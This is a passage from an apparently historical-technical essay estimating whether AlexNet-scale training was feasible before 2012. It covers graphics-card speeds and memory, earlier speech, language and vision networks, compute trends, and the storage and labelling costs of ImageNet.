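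The GTX 280 result is more surprising because the processor used Goto's matrix-multiplication library, one of the fastest available. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, found a speedup of 16 for a network with 4 million weights and 73 for one with 45 million. The card's sustained rate rose only slightly, from about 230 to 260 GFLOP/s, while the processor's fell from 14 to 3.6. The paper does not explain the drop. If the processor had sustained 14 GFLOP/s on the larger network, the speedup would have been about 19.

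A well-programmed four-core PC from 2007 would have needed four to six months for an AlexNet run that would take four weeks on a graphics card. A 110-fold speedup for the card, taken literally, would imply eight years on the processor.

### How long each card would have needed

Nvidia's advertised peak rates are too high for this purpose. The technical brief lists 518 GFLOP/s for the 8800 GTX and 933 for the GTX 280, but the cards reach these rates only if each processor does a multiply-add and a separate multiplication in every cycle. Neural networks have little use for the separate multiplication. *Heterogeneous Computing using GPGPUs*, a blog post on the chip's design, divides the GTX 280's figure into 622 GFLOP/s from multiply-adds and 311 from the separate multiplications. Removing the same third from the 8800 GTX's figure leaves about 346 GFLOP/s, the peak that Lahabar and colleagues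 give.

At 33% utilisation, close to what Krizhevsky's program reached on the GTX 580, the times are:

8800 GTX: 4.7 × 10^17 ÷ (346 × 10^9 × 0.33) ≈ 4.1 million seconds, or 48 days

GTX 280: 4.7 × 10^17 ÷ (622 × 10^9 × 0.33) ≈ 2.3 million seconds, or 27 days

| Card | On sale | Peak rate (GFLOP/s) | Best matrix-multiplication rate (GFLOP/s) | Memory | One run | One run, half-width network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
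| 8800 GTX | November 2006 | 346 | about 190 | 768 MB | 48 days | 25 days |
| GTX 280 | June 2008 | 622 | 375 | 1 GB | 27 days | 14 days |

Whether an older card could have reached 33% depends first on how fast it multiplied matrices. In 2007, CUBLAS multiplied matrices at about 120 GFLOP/s on an 8800 GTX, or 35% of the card's peak. A full training program using CUBLAS would have been slower. If the program reached three-quarters of the multiplication rate, as a good program on an ordinary processor could, training would have taken two months.

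The software soon improved. In *Benchmarking GPUs to tune dense linear algebra*, Volkov and Demmel (2008) present a multiplication routine up to 60% faster than Nvidia's, which would bring the 8800 GTX to about 190 GFLOP/s. In *A Note on Auto-tuning GEMM for GPUs*, Li, Dongarra and Tomov (2009) report a best rate of 375 GFLOP/s on the GTX 280. They describe this speed as hard to reach because programmers had to work out undocumented details of the chip. Most researchers did not have to repeat that work, since Nvidia built Volkov's routine into CUBLAS 2.0. A training program then needed only 55% to 60% of that library's multiplication rate to reach 33% of the card's peak speed.

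Programs that did more than multiply matrices also ran fast enough. An early version of Volkov and Demmel's paper reports about 300 GFLOP/s for solving linear equations on two 8-series cards, or 150 per card. Baboulin, Dongarra and Tomov reached 160 GFLOP/s on a similar problem with a single Quadro FX 5600, a workstation card of the same generation.

Raina and colleagues' rate is the most relevant because they measured it while training a neural network. For each example, their method passes numbers through the weights three times and then calculates two sets of weight changes, which takes five multiply-adds, or ten operations, per weight. The card processed a million examples with a network of 45 million weights in 1,726 seconds, so it sustained about 261 GFLOP/s, or 42% of its peak. At that rate, training AlexNet would have taken three weeks. But their network was fully connected, while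 most of AlexNet's arithmetic is in convolutional layers, which were harder to run efficiently.

The evidence for convolutional networks is less favourable. Strigl and colleagues combined unrolling with CUBLAS, much as a group trying to train AlexNet might have done, and sustained only about 28 GFLOP/s. At that speed, the AlexNet run would have taken six and a half months. Most of the lost speed was avoidable, because they updated the weights after every image and used networks much smaller than AlexNet, so each step had too little work to use the card fully.

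The older cards also lacked a general cache for their main memory, so programmers had to manage the fast memory on the chip by hand. In *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues found that their program ran two to three times as fast on a GTX 480, which had such a cache, as on a GTX 285. The newer card's peak rate was only about 1.9 times as high, so the program probably used the older card less efficiently. At 22% utilisation instead of 33%, training AlexNet would have taken ten weeks on the 8800 GTX and about six on the GTX 280.

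A group could also have put two cards in one PC, as Krizhevsky later did. Nvidia already sold the 8800 GTX and the GTX 280 for use in pairs for gaming. Two GTX 280s would have finished training in about two weeks if the network divided well between them. The cards would have had to exchange 244 MB of gradients for each minibatch, but this would have taken only a fraction of the 1.4 seconds that the pair needed for the minibatch's arithmetic at 33% utilisation.

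### Fitting the network on the card

Krizhevsky's program needed too much memory to run on an 8800 GTX or a GTX 280 without changes. The 650 MB version, which processes each minibatch in pieces of 16 images, would have fitted on either.

On the 8800 GTX, this leaves a little over 100 MB for the picture on the monitor and for working space, such as the tables that unrolling creates. If that was not enough, using pieces of eight images would have saved another 80 MB. The GTX 280 had 1,024 MB, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 280*. That was enough for pieces of 32 images, which need about 810 MB.

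Processing the images in small pieces of 16 would barely have slowed the 8800 GTX. For each piece, the card would have had to move about 0.9 GB of fully connected weights and momentum. At 86 GB per second, this would have taken 11 milliseconds, compared with about 600 milliseconds for the arithmetic.

By the end of 2007, a researcher could have bought a card with enough speed and memory, used a library to multiply matrices on it, and read Chellapilla and colleagues' explanation of how to turn convolutional layers into matrix multiplications. The researcher would still have had to write the rest of the program and fit it in the card's 768 MB of memory.

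### What researchers did with the cards

Within a year of the GTX 280's release, Raina and colleagues used one to train a four-layer network with 96 million weights, more than AlexNet has. The card cut the training time from several weeks to about a day. The network was a deep belief network, which learns patterns from unlabelled images one layer at a time. It didn't reuse filters across the image, so each weight took part in only a few operations per example. AlexNet has fewer weights, but training it on the same card would have taken about four weeks.

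Scherer and Behnke, at the University of Bonn, were working with convolutional networks and had far more hardware. Their 2009 paper shows two desktop computers with eight graphics chips each, which they planned to use for training on large photographs. At 33% utilisation, sixteen chips of that generation would have sustained about 3 TFLOP/s, three times the rate of AlexNet's two cards. By then they had trained their networks on a set of 24,300 pairs of greyscale pictures of toys. They noted that the card's 1 GB of memory limited their largest networks to a few dozen examples at a time, but a few dozen is enough to train AlexNet.

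In 2011, Cireşan and colleagues at the Swiss institute IDSIA had a computer with two GTX 480s and two GTX 580s, the latter being the card used to train AlexNet a year later. Their large fully connected network had read handwritten digits with an error of 0.35% in 2010, and a convolutional network matched that result in 2011. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, they reached an error of 19.5%, better than any earlier result. They put their speedup at 10 to 60 times, again compared with processor code that only the compiler had optimised.

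Their largest experiment used about as much card time as AlexNet. To measure how much the error varied from run to run, they trained a network on the toy pictures 100 times. Each epoch took 35 minutes, and a run needed about five:

100 runs × 5 epochs × 35 minutes ≈ 12 days on one card

Training AlexNet took five to six days on two graphics cards, or 10 to 12 days of card time. By 2011, Cireşan and colleagues were using that much card time to repeat a single experiment.

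Raschka's *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?* lists four groups that trained convolutional networks on graphics cards before AlexNet: Chellapilla's in 2006, Uetz and Behnke in 2009, Strigl's in 2010 and Cireşan's in 2011. AlexNet won its contest in the autumn of 2012, nearly six years after the 8800 GTX went on sale and five years after the release of CUDA. The GTX 280, which would have been considerably easier to use, had been on sale for a little over four years.

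## How large were the networks people did train at the time?

In 2004, speech researchers in Berkeley, California, trained a speech recogniser on ordinary PCs with roughly half the arithmetic Krizhevsky used to train AlexNet eight years later. A convolutional network for recognising objects, published in 2004, took about 1/80,000 as much arithmetic as AlexNet.

| Network | Hardware | Weights | Time for one run | Operations | Share of AlexNet |
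|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast speech, ICSI (1998) | Custom boards | 2.5 million | 21 days | up to 5.4 × 10^15 | 1% |
| Language model, Montreal (2003) | 40 Athlon processors | 11.9 million | 3 weeks | 4.2 × 10^15 | 0.9% |
| Object recogniser, New York (2004) | Not published | 91,000 | A few hours (estimate) | 5.8 × 10^12 | 0.001% |
| Telephone speech, ICSI (2004), one network | Dual-processor PC | 8 million | 6–9 weeks (estimate) | 4.7–6.7 × 10^16 | 10–14% |
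| Telephone speech, ICSI (2004), all four networks | Dual-processor PCs | 32 million | | 1.9–2.7 × 10^17 | 40–57% |
| AlexNet (2012) | Two GTX 580 cards | 61 million | 5–6 days | 4.7 × 10^17 | 100% |

The operation counts are estimates based on the networks' published sizes and the same rule used for the AlexNet count, which gives six operations per weight per example for a fully connected layer.

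### Three weeks on custom boards

The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley used neural networks to recognise speech throughout the 1990s, when most speech groups did not. Its networks took in nine frames, or short slices of sound, and estimated which of 54 speech sounds the middle frame belonged to. A separate statistical program then turned the estimates into words. *Size matters* (Ellis and Morgan, 1999) reports that the networks had a single large hidden layer and improved as the group added hidden units and training speech together.

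Networks of this size needed special hardware. UC Berkeley's *Construction of a Connectionist Network Supercomputer* (1997) is the final report on a five-year project funded by the US Navy. The project began in the early 1990s with the question of whether networks with several million weights would be useful. No computer on the market could train one in a reasonable time, so the team designed its own processor, called T0, and built more than 50 boards with it. Each speech researcher got a board in their workstation, and the group shared a machine with four boards. The report calls training a "key bottleneck" in developing speech recognisers.

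Ellis (1998), in *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort*, lists three of the networks the group trained that year:

| Hidden units | Hours of speech | Training time | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 | 4 days | 38.6% |
| 4,000 | 74 | 7 days | 35.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 | 21 days | 31.6% |

The largest network had 252 inputs (nine frames of 28 numbers each), 8,000 hidden units and 54 outputs, so it had 8,000 × (252 + 54) ≈ 2.4 million weights. At one frame every 16 milliseconds, 142 hours of speech is 32 million frames.

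Ellis does not say how many passes the training made, but the speed of the boards sets an upper limit on the arithmetic. Engineers rated such machines in connection updates per second, where one connection update is all the work that training does on one weight for one example. Ellis (1998), in *SPRACH*, slides from March of that year, gives a top speed of 500 million per second for five boards. At six operations per update,

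21 days × 86,400 seconds × 500 million updates × 6 ≈ 5.4 × 10^15 operations

That is about one ninetieth of the AlexNet run. The project's final report gives a speed of over a billion updates per second for only four boards, which would double the limit. The lower speed is more likely. Later slides by Ellis (1999) put the largest network at 24 days and 10^15 operations. That is 480 million operations per second, which almost exactly matches the speed of the five boards if Ellis counted each connection update as one operation.

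The boards did the equivalent of 3 GFLOP/s, though in fixed-point numbers, a simpler format than AlexNet's. A PC with a 1 GHz Pentium III, bought two years later, would have trained at less than half that speed. The boards would have needed about five years to train AlexNet if they could have held it, but UC Berkeley rates the four-board machine for networks of 5 million weights.

ICSI already knew the two ways of dividing a network's training that a cluster would have needed for AlexNet. Ellis's March slides list "pattern parallel" (data-parallel) and "network parallel" (model-parallel) software for the boards. The hardware project had also produced PHiPAC, a program that generates fast matrix-multiplication code for whatever processor it runs on, and distributed it for free over the internet.

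In the US government's evaluation that autumn, however, the system that ICSI had built with its European partners got about 21% of words wrong, while the best systems, which mostly relied on other methods, got 13% to 14% wrong. That result would have given people little reason in 1998 to spend more on large neural networks.

### Half an AlexNet on ordinary PCs

By 2004 ICSI no longer needed its own chips. It used PCs with two processors each to train its networks for that year's government evaluation of telephone speech recognition (Morgan, Zhu and colleagues, 2005, *Pushing the Envelope—Aside*). These networks supplied extra inputs to the conventional recogniser instead of replacing it, as earlier ones had, and this cut its share of wrong words from 20.3% to 18.3%.

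There were four networks, two for men's voices and two for women's. For each sex, one network took about a tenth of a second of sound as input and the other took half a second. Each network had about 8 million weights and was trained on about 1,000 hours of speech, or 360 million frames at 100 frames per second.

The group did not use all the data from the beginning. A network can learn the rough outlines of a task from a small sample, so the first epoch used an eighth of the speech, the second a quarter and the third a half. Three more epochs followed, with the step size halved each time. Morgan and colleagues' diagram of the schedule labels only the first three amounts, but the last three epochs presumably used everything, since they say that each network was trained on all 360 million frames. The arithmetic is then:

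passes through the data: 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.875

one network: 8 million weights × 6 × 360 million frames × 3.875 ≈ 6.7 × 10^16 operations

four networks: 4 × 6.7 × 10^16 ≈ 2.7 × 10^17 operations

This is 57% of the AlexNet run, but the estimate is somewhat too high. As in AlexNet, the weights next to the inputs need only four operations each instead of six, and they make up most of the weights in a network with one hidden layer. Later ICSI networks had 351 inputs. With that many inputs and around 50 outputs, nearly 90% of the weights would need only four operations, and the total for the four networks would be 1.9 × 10^17 operations, or 40% of AlexNet's. The half-width version of AlexNet, which would still have won the 2012 contest, needs about 2.5 × 10^17.

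Zhu, Stolcke and colleagues (2005) report in *Using MLP features in SRI's conversational speech recognition system* that they had to develop a series of time-saving techniques to train on so much speech, which suggests that training time was a serious problem. If each PC had two 3 GHz processors running at half their peak rate, for a combined 12 GFLOP/s, training one network would have taken six to nine weeks. Four PCs could have trained all four networks at once.

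Morgan and colleagues explain that training time became a problem because the networks helped most when their size grew in proportion to the data. Doubling the data therefore meant four times as much arithmetic, which they call "a great burden for experimentation". Training separate networks for men and women halved the arithmetic, because each network had half the weights and half the data, and so needed a quarter of the arithmetic of one big network. Increasing the amount of data over the course of training saved another 35% compared with six full epochs. They also considered clusters, but thought slow communication between processors would limit the benefit.

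AlexNet would have been harder to train on the same machines, even though the total computation is similar. The ICSI networks were trained in separate runs, so the PCs did not need to exchange data. The largest run took at most 14% of the computation needed for AlexNet. One of the dual-processor PCs would have needed about 15 months to train AlexNet, and splitting the work among several PCs would have caused the communication problems that Morgan and colleagues wanted to avoid.

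The networks were also much simpler, with one hidden layer and no convolutions to unroll. The weights of one network took up only 32 MB, so memory was not a concern. ICSI did more than ten times as many example presentations per network as Krizhevsky did for AlexNet, but each presentation took at most about a ninetieth of the arithmetic. Still, the ICSI runs show that an academic group could carry out 10^17 operations of neural network training in 2004.

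### A language model on a cluster

The other large run of those years was at the University of Montreal, where Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues trained a network to predict the next word of a text from the previous five (*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, 2003). The network represented each word as a list of 100 numbers, learned during training, and gave a probability for each of the 17,964 words in its vocabulary. The group's largest experiment used 14 million words of Associated Press news.

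By their formula, the network had 11.9 million weights. Nearly all the arithmetic was in the output layer, because the network had to calculate a score for all 17,964 words every time it predicted one. Each score drew on 500 numbers for the five previous words and on 60 hidden units, plus one constant:

17,964 × 561 ≈ 10.1 million multiply-adds per word predicted

10.1 million × 2 × 3 × 14 million words × 5 epochs ≈ 4.2 × 10^15 operations

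The run took three weeks on 40 processors of a cluster with 1.2 GHz Athlon chips. Its arithmetic was less than 1% of AlexNet's.

The 40 processors together sustained only about 2.3 GFLOP/s, or 0.06 GFLOP/s each. A 1 GHz Pentium III with a well-written program would have been more than 20 times as fast as one of them. Communication took only a fifteenth of the time, so the cluster's network does not explain the low speed. Bengio and colleagues changed the weights after every word, and they name memory access as a limiting factor. They also seem to have used 64-bit numbers, since they say the weights of their largest network took up almost 100 MB, which fits 11.9 million weights at eight bytes each.

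With minibatches and a tuned library, a single 3 GHz Pentium 4 could have done the same arithmetic in about a week. Bengio and colleagues considered processing several words at a time, mainly to reduce communication on slower computer networks, but they warned that large groups would slow learning. A small minibatch would probably have slowed it only a little. If each of their 40 processors had matched a well-programmed Pentium III, together they could have done the arithmetic for the whole AlexNet run in about 100 days, not counting communication time.

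Their method of dividing the work was better than their use of the processors. They gave each processor a share of the output units, having rejected plain data parallelism because exchanging all the weights would have taken too long. The processors then only had to exchange a sum and the effects of the hidden units and word lists on the error. This is model parallelism applied to a large fully connected layer, much as Krizhevsky later proposed for AlexNet. A university group had it working by 2002, which makes it more plausible that someone could have used it to train AlexNet on a cluster of PCs.

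They also tried a computer whose processors share one memory. Their first program made the processors wait for permission to change the weights. When they let every processor write at any time, some changes were lost, but learning did not seem to suffer. Google's Downpour system used a similar idea on a far larger scale ten years later.

The network predicted the news text about 8% better than the best conventional model, by the standard measure for language models. It showed no sign of overfitting after five epochs, and Bengio and colleagues thought this might be because they had run so few. More computing would probably have improved it.

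### An object recogniser that trained in hours

In computer vision, the convolutional networks of the time were tiny by comparison. LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004), in *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, photographed 50 toys from many angles and under different lights, and trained a network to tell animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars apart. The network took in a pair of 96-by-96-pixel images, one from each of two cameras. It had 90,575 weights and needed 3.9 million multiply-adds for each pair. Training changed the weights about 250,000 times, once per pair:

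3.9 million × 2 × 3 × 250,000 ≈ 5.8 × 10^12 operations

LeCun and colleagues do not give the training time. Steinkraus and colleagues' plain program ran at about 0.42 GFLOP/s on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, and at that rate training would have taken four hours. Tuned code might have finished in 15 minutes. A group willing to wait as long as ICSI did could have trained a network hundreds of times larger on the same computer.

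LeCun and colleagues ran into the limits of their computers that year with the methods they compared with their convolutional network. Support vector machines had not finished training on the full-size image pairs after several days, and they were too slow to try on the larger sets, which had up to 291,600 pairs. The convolutional network could handle every set. On the simplest one, it got 6.6% of the test images wrong, compared with 12.6% for the best support vector machine.

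There are signs that more computing would also have helped the network. On the hardest set, which showed the toys against cluttered backgrounds, it got 16.7% wrong in 2004. *Invariant Recognition* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2005) reported an error of 7.8% on a set of the same description and size, with a network of almost the same size. The slides give no reason for the improvement. Longer training is one possibility, since 250,000 changes to the weights would not have covered all 291,600 training pairs once.

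The group had reasons to keep the network small. Its demonstration found toys in live video on a laptop at several frames per second, and a larger network would have run more slowly. The 2005 slides also present the small number of filters as an advantage of the method. The object recogniser was only about 50% larger than the network LeCun described in 1998.

### Why training computation followed Moore's law

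OpenAI extended its survey of training runs back to 1959 and found that the computation used to train well-known systems doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law for the number of transistors on a chip. From 2012 on, it doubled every 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), which covers more than 120 systems, gives a doubling time of 20 months for the earlier period and about six months for the later one. Epoch AI places the change between 2010 and 2012 and prefers 2010, because several systems before AlexNet already had the main features of deep learning.

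ICSI's networks fit the earlier trend closely. The arithmetic for a single network grew about twelvefold between 1998 and 2004, doubling every 20 months.

Supercomputers of the time could have done far more arithmetic than these training runs needed. At its Linpack rate, Virginia Tech's System X could have done the arithmetic for all four of ICSI's 2004 networks in about seven hours, and for the object recogniser in half a second. No program would have run that efficiently, but the gap is so large that the limit of the world's hardware can't explain the trend. The arithmetic would also have doubled every two years if each generation of researchers had used one ordinary computer for a few weeks, because ordinary computers improved at about that rate.

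OpenAI found that the computing used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold in about six years after 2012, while doubling every two years would have given a factor of eight. It attributes the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Growth that fast is possible only if earlier runs left most of the available computing unused. Some of the increase depended on new technology, including chips designed for neural networks and methods for training with very large minibatches, so more spending alone could not have achieved all of it in 2005.

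OpenAI suggests that growth was slow before 2012 probably because of limits on both usable computing and willingness to spend. Funding for AI rose and collapsed several times between 1959 and 2012, but OpenAI found that these swings had little effect on the trend in the size of training runs, which seems to count against spending as a factor. A likely reason is that most groups trained networks on computers they already had, so a larger run mainly meant a longer wait.

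Some groups accepted longer training runs than AlexNet's, which took less than a week. ICSI in 1998 and the Montreal group each let a run go on for three weeks, and the 2004 speech networks probably took longer. A researcher with a GTX 280 in 2008 could have trained the half-width AlexNet in about two weeks, and the full network in a few days more than three weeks.

Researchers using ICSI's computers did not always train the largest network they could. *Articulatory Feature Classifiers Trained on 2000 hours of Telephone Speech*, by Frankel, Magimai-Doss and colleagues, describes eight networks they trained on those computers for a workshop in 2006. The largest had about 0.9 million weights, roughly a ninth as many as each of the 2004 networks, although it was trained on more speech. They chose the sizes using a rule for how much data there should be per weight.

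The trend also depends on the choice of systems. OpenAI chose relatively well-known results, and Epoch AI looked for systems that had a major historical influence, clearly improved on earlier results or had more than 1,000 citations. A network that supplied extra inputs to someone else's speech recogniser could easily be left out, even if it was one of the largest of its year. OpenAI expects its estimates for years before 2012 to be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

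Whether AlexNet looks like a leap therefore depends on whether it is compared with earlier networks for vision or for speech. At Epoch AI's rate of one doubling every 20 months, training runs would have grown about 28-fold between 2004 and 2012. Growth at that rate from the object recogniser would give 1.6 × 10^14 operations, and AlexNet used nearly 3,000 times as many. The same growth from one of ICSI's telephone speech networks would give as much as 1.9 × 10^18 operations, four times as many as AlexNet used.

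In 2004, a single ICSI network took around 10,000 times as much arithmetic as the object recogniser. Both groups could buy the same processors, so hardware cannot explain the difference. Speech researchers had years of evidence that larger networks made fewer mistakes if the training data grew too, and they had about 2,000 hours of transcribed telephone calls to train on. LeCun and colleagues described their dataset as the largest public one for recognising general categories of objects, but its training half showed only 25 toys, which a network of AlexNet's size would probably have memorised.

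## Could the training images have been gathered, stored and read?

Any PC sold from 2000 onwards could have stored AlexNet's training images and read them fast enough. The images would have filled two-thirds of a 40 GB disk, which cost about $200 in 2000. Labelling them would have been much harder. Without the online labour market that Amazon opened in 2005, it would have taken between 4,000 and 31,000 hours of work and cost $40,000 to $300,000.

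### Disk space

Uncompressed, AlexNet's training images of 256 by 256 pixels would have taken up 196,608 bytes each:

1.2 million images × 196,608 bytes ≈ 236 GB

The same images needed only 27 GB as JPEG files, according to the slides for *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. That is about 22.5 KB per image. The program cropped and mirrored the images during training, so those versions took up no disk space.

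| Year | Common desktop disk | Price | Disks for 27 GB | Disks for 236 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 40 GB | $200 | 1 | 6 ($1,200) |
| 2004 | 200 GB | $150 | 1 | 2 ($300) |
| 2008 | 1,000 GB | $150 | 1 | 1 ($150) |

The disk sizes and prices are rough estimates. Even if they are wrong by a factor of two, only storing the images uncompressed in 2000 would have been a serious expense, and no group needed to do that.

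### Reading speed

A run of fifty days, about what an 8800 GTX would have needed, uses images at this rate:

108 million presentations ÷ 4.32 million seconds = 25 images per second

25 × 22.5 KB ≈ 0.56 MB per second

A disk that reads 25 MB per second is more than 40 times faster than this. But it reaches that speed only when it reads files in the order they lie on the disk, and training works best with the images in random order. A disk of that period takes roughly 13 milliseconds to jump to a new place, so 25 jumps per second would take up about a third of the time. A program could avoid nearly all of these jumps by shuffling the images once, writing them to disk in the shuffled order and reading them straight through.

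The processor also has to turn each JPEG file back into pixels. DVD video uses a similar kind of compression, and an ordinary PC in 2000 could play a DVD in software, decoding about 10 million pixels per second. The training run needs only about 1.6 million pixels per second (25 images of 65,536 pixels each). In a computer with an 8800 GTX, the card does the training, so the processor has plenty of time to decode the images.

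Slower machines need fewer images per second. A 3 GHz Pentium 4 training the network alone for 2.2 years would use about 1.6 images per second and spend around 1% of its time decoding them. In the cluster of 64 PCs, each machine would need a new image only every two or three seconds.

### How ImageNet was made

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li led the project that produced ImageNet. Its categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, including about 80,000 sets for nouns. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team searched the web for pictures of each category and then paid people to check them.

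Search engines returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the team had to vary its queries. For the whippet, a small racing dog, the team also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". It translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian and sent them to several search engines. After removing duplicates, it had more than 10,000 candidate pictures per category on average.

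Most of the candidate images were wrong. Deng and colleagues put the average accuracy of image search at around 10%. *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things* (Li, 2010) gives a higher figure for mammals, 26%, but accuracy ranged from 80% for the bottlenose dolphin to 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

The team had the pictures checked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people did small tasks for small payments. Workers saw a page of candidates with a definition of the category and clicked on the pictures that matched. Workers made mistakes and disagreed, so the team first had at least ten of them vote on a sample from each category to estimate how reliable their votes were. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. The team therefore collected more votes for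 the harder categories. When a separate group of people checked a sample of the finished categories, 99.7% of the pictures were in the right category.

Li (2013) reports in *Large-Scale Visual Recognition Powered by Big Data and Big Crowd* that more than 50,000 workers looked at over 160 million pictures and made over 550 million yes-or-no decisions. Their work produced 14 million labelled images. The collection grew from nothing in July 2008 to 3 million images that December. At this pace, 1.2 million images would have taken two months.

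The work strained the finances of Li's laboratory for two years, according to Understanding AI. At an optimistic price of ten cents per thousand decisions, 550 million decisions would have cost $55,000. A worker who made two decisions a second without a break would have earned 72 cents an hour. Kauffman (2026), who worked on the platform, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that the work was typically underpaid. Much of the saving over student labour probably came from low pay. The other advantage was speed, because thousands of people could work at once.

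### The same labour before Mechanical Turk

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in late 2005, and Li's team did not discover it until the summer of 2008. The original plan was to hire Princeton undergraduates, at $10 an hour according to the newsletter Turing Post. Li's 2010 slides estimate how long that would have taken, with three people checking each picture at two pictures a second:

40,000 categories × 10,000 candidates × 3 ÷ 2 per second = 600 million seconds, or 19 years

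This assumes one student working day and night. The 167,000 hours of work would have cost $1.7 million at $10 an hour. Li's 2013 slides give similar estimates for graduate students of 20 years and more than $2 million.

But AlexNet needed only the contest's 1,000 categories, not 40,000. The same formula gives 15 million seconds for those, or about 4,200 hours. The estimate is somewhat higher when based on the team's actual experience of making about 39 decisions for every image it kept. At that rate, 1.2 million images would have taken 47 million decisions, or 6,500 hours at two per second.

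Two pictures a second is a very fast pace to keep up for hours. Li had personally checked the 9,000 images of an earlier collection, Caltech-101, which took a few months. At that rate, one person would have needed more than 30 years to check 1.2 million images, although Li was presumably doing other work during those months.

*Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, by von Ahn and Dabbish, describes the ESP Game, which collected image labels online before Mechanical Turk existed. Two strangers see the same picture and each type words that might describe it. When both have typed the same word, they score points and the word becomes a label for the picture. The game opened in August 2003, and in four months 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images.

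A pair of players produced 3.89 labels a minute on average. One label for each of AlexNet's training images would therefore take:

1.2 million ÷ 3.89 per minute ≈ 308,000 minutes × 2 players ≈ 10,300 hours

| Method for 1.2 million images | Hours of work | Cost at $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Li's plan, cut to 1,000 categories | 4,200 | $42,000 |
| ImageNet's actual number of decisions, two per second | 6,500 | $65,000 |
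| The same, one decision every two seconds | 26,000 | $260,000 |
| ESP Game rate, one label per image | 10,300 | $103,000 |
| ESP Game rate, three labels per image | 31,000 | $310,000 |

Twenty students working ten hours a week would have needed eight months for the second row and two and a half years for the third. The cost is similar to that of the 64-PC cluster, which was about $105,000. This was feasible for a funded project but not for a student working alone.

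Unpaid players of the ESP Game typed about as many labels in its first four months as AlexNet had training images, but those labels would not have replaced ImageNet's. Deng and colleagues point out that players tend to agree on general words such as "bird" and rarely on "sparrow", and that a label such as "bank" could mean a riverside or a building. The game pushes later players towards more specific words by forbidding those that earlier players agreed on. Even so, checking search results suits a contest like ImageNet's better, because the search query supplies the specific name and the worker only has to confirm that the image matches it.

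### Did the web hold enough pictures?

Google's image search covered 425 million pictures when von Ahn and Dabbish wrote their paper. ImageNet's workers looked at about 11 candidates for every accepted image, so a set of 1.2 million images would have required about 14 million candidates, or 3% of Google's index.

Downloading the images was feasible. ImageNet's pictures averaged about 400 by 350 pixels. At AlexNet's level of compression, a picture that size takes up about 48 KB, so all the candidates would have taken up about 660 GB. A connection of 10 million bits per second, modest for a university at the time, could have transferred this in six days if the websites had sent the pictures fast enough. A program could have shrunk each picture on arrival and deleted the rejects later.

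Finding 1,200 correct pictures for each of 1,000 categories would have been harder. By 2009 the photo-sharing site Flickr alone held more than 3 billion photos, at least seven times as many pictures as Google had indexed in 2003. If there had been one-seventh as many candidate pictures, a typical category would have had about 1,400 instead of 10,000, and between 140 and 370 of them would have been correct.

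That estimate is crude, and it may be too pessimistic. The limits on search results also reduced the number of images ImageNet could collect, and a group could have picked categories with plenty of pictures. Li's team found 69,000 candidates for "kitty" but only 107 for the striped muishond, a small African carnivore. In 2003 or 2004 a group could probably have filled several hundred categories of common animals and objects, but probably not categories as narrow as ImageNet's 147 categories of dog. In 2000 even the common categories would have been difficult to fill, because Google did not offer image search until 2001 and few people owned digital cameras.

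### The collections that existed

Researchers who did not want to build their own collection had much smaller ones to choose from. The table includes NORB, a collection of pictures of toys that LeCun and colleagues published in 2004. The table's last column divides AlexNet's 61 million weights by the number of images in each collection.

| Collection | Date | Images | Categories | AlexNet weights per image |
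|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 2003 | 9,000 | 101 | 6,800 |
| NORB, largest training set | 2004 | 291,600 pairs | 5 | 210 |
| LabelMe | 2005 | 37,000 | about 200 | 1,600 |
| PASCAL VOC | 2006–2012 | 30,000 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Lotus Hill | 2007 | 50,000 | about 200 | 1,200 |
| Tiny Images | 2008 | 80 million | about 80,000 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet contest | 2012 | 1.2 million | 1,000 | 51 |

Two of these datasets were less useful than their size suggests. NORB's largest training set showed only 25 different toys, each more than 11,000 times. Tiny Images had far more pictures than the ImageNet contest, but they were only 32 pixels square and came straight from search engines without being checked. Deng and colleagues estimate that 10% to 25% were correctly labeled.

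Skipping the checking would have hurt accuracy. Deng and colleagues tested a simple program that labels a new picture by finding the most similar ones in a collection. It did better with ImageNet's checked pictures than with the unchecked candidates, even when both sets were shrunk to 32 pixels square. A neural network might have coped better with wrong labels, but most of its training pictures would still have been mislabelled.

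The other four collections, Caltech-101, LabelMe, PASCAL VOC and Lotus Hill, together held about 126,000 images, a tenth of AlexNet's training set. Their makers had different aims. LabelMe and Lotus Hill, for example, recorded the outlines of objects, which takes much longer than confirming a category. In *Where have we been?*, Li and Deng (2017) contrast this attention to detail with their own choice to aim for scale.

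### Why a large network needs many images

Training rewards a network only for right answers on the training images. A network can get those answers by learning what cats have in common, or by picking up accidental details, such as the carpet in one photograph and the watermark on another. Those details don't help with new pictures, so a network that relies on them overfits.

A network with enough weights can memorise the correct answers for its training images. Recording which of Caltech-101's categories an image belongs to takes a little under 7 bits, so the answers for all 9,000 images would fit in about 7.5 KB, while AlexNet's weights occupy 244 MB. A vast number of settings of those weights would label every training image correctly, and training on so few images does little to steer the network towards the settings that also work on new images. Adding images rules out more of the settings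 that rely on coincidences, such as identifying a cat by the carpet beneath it, because the same carpet will also appear under dogs and chairs.

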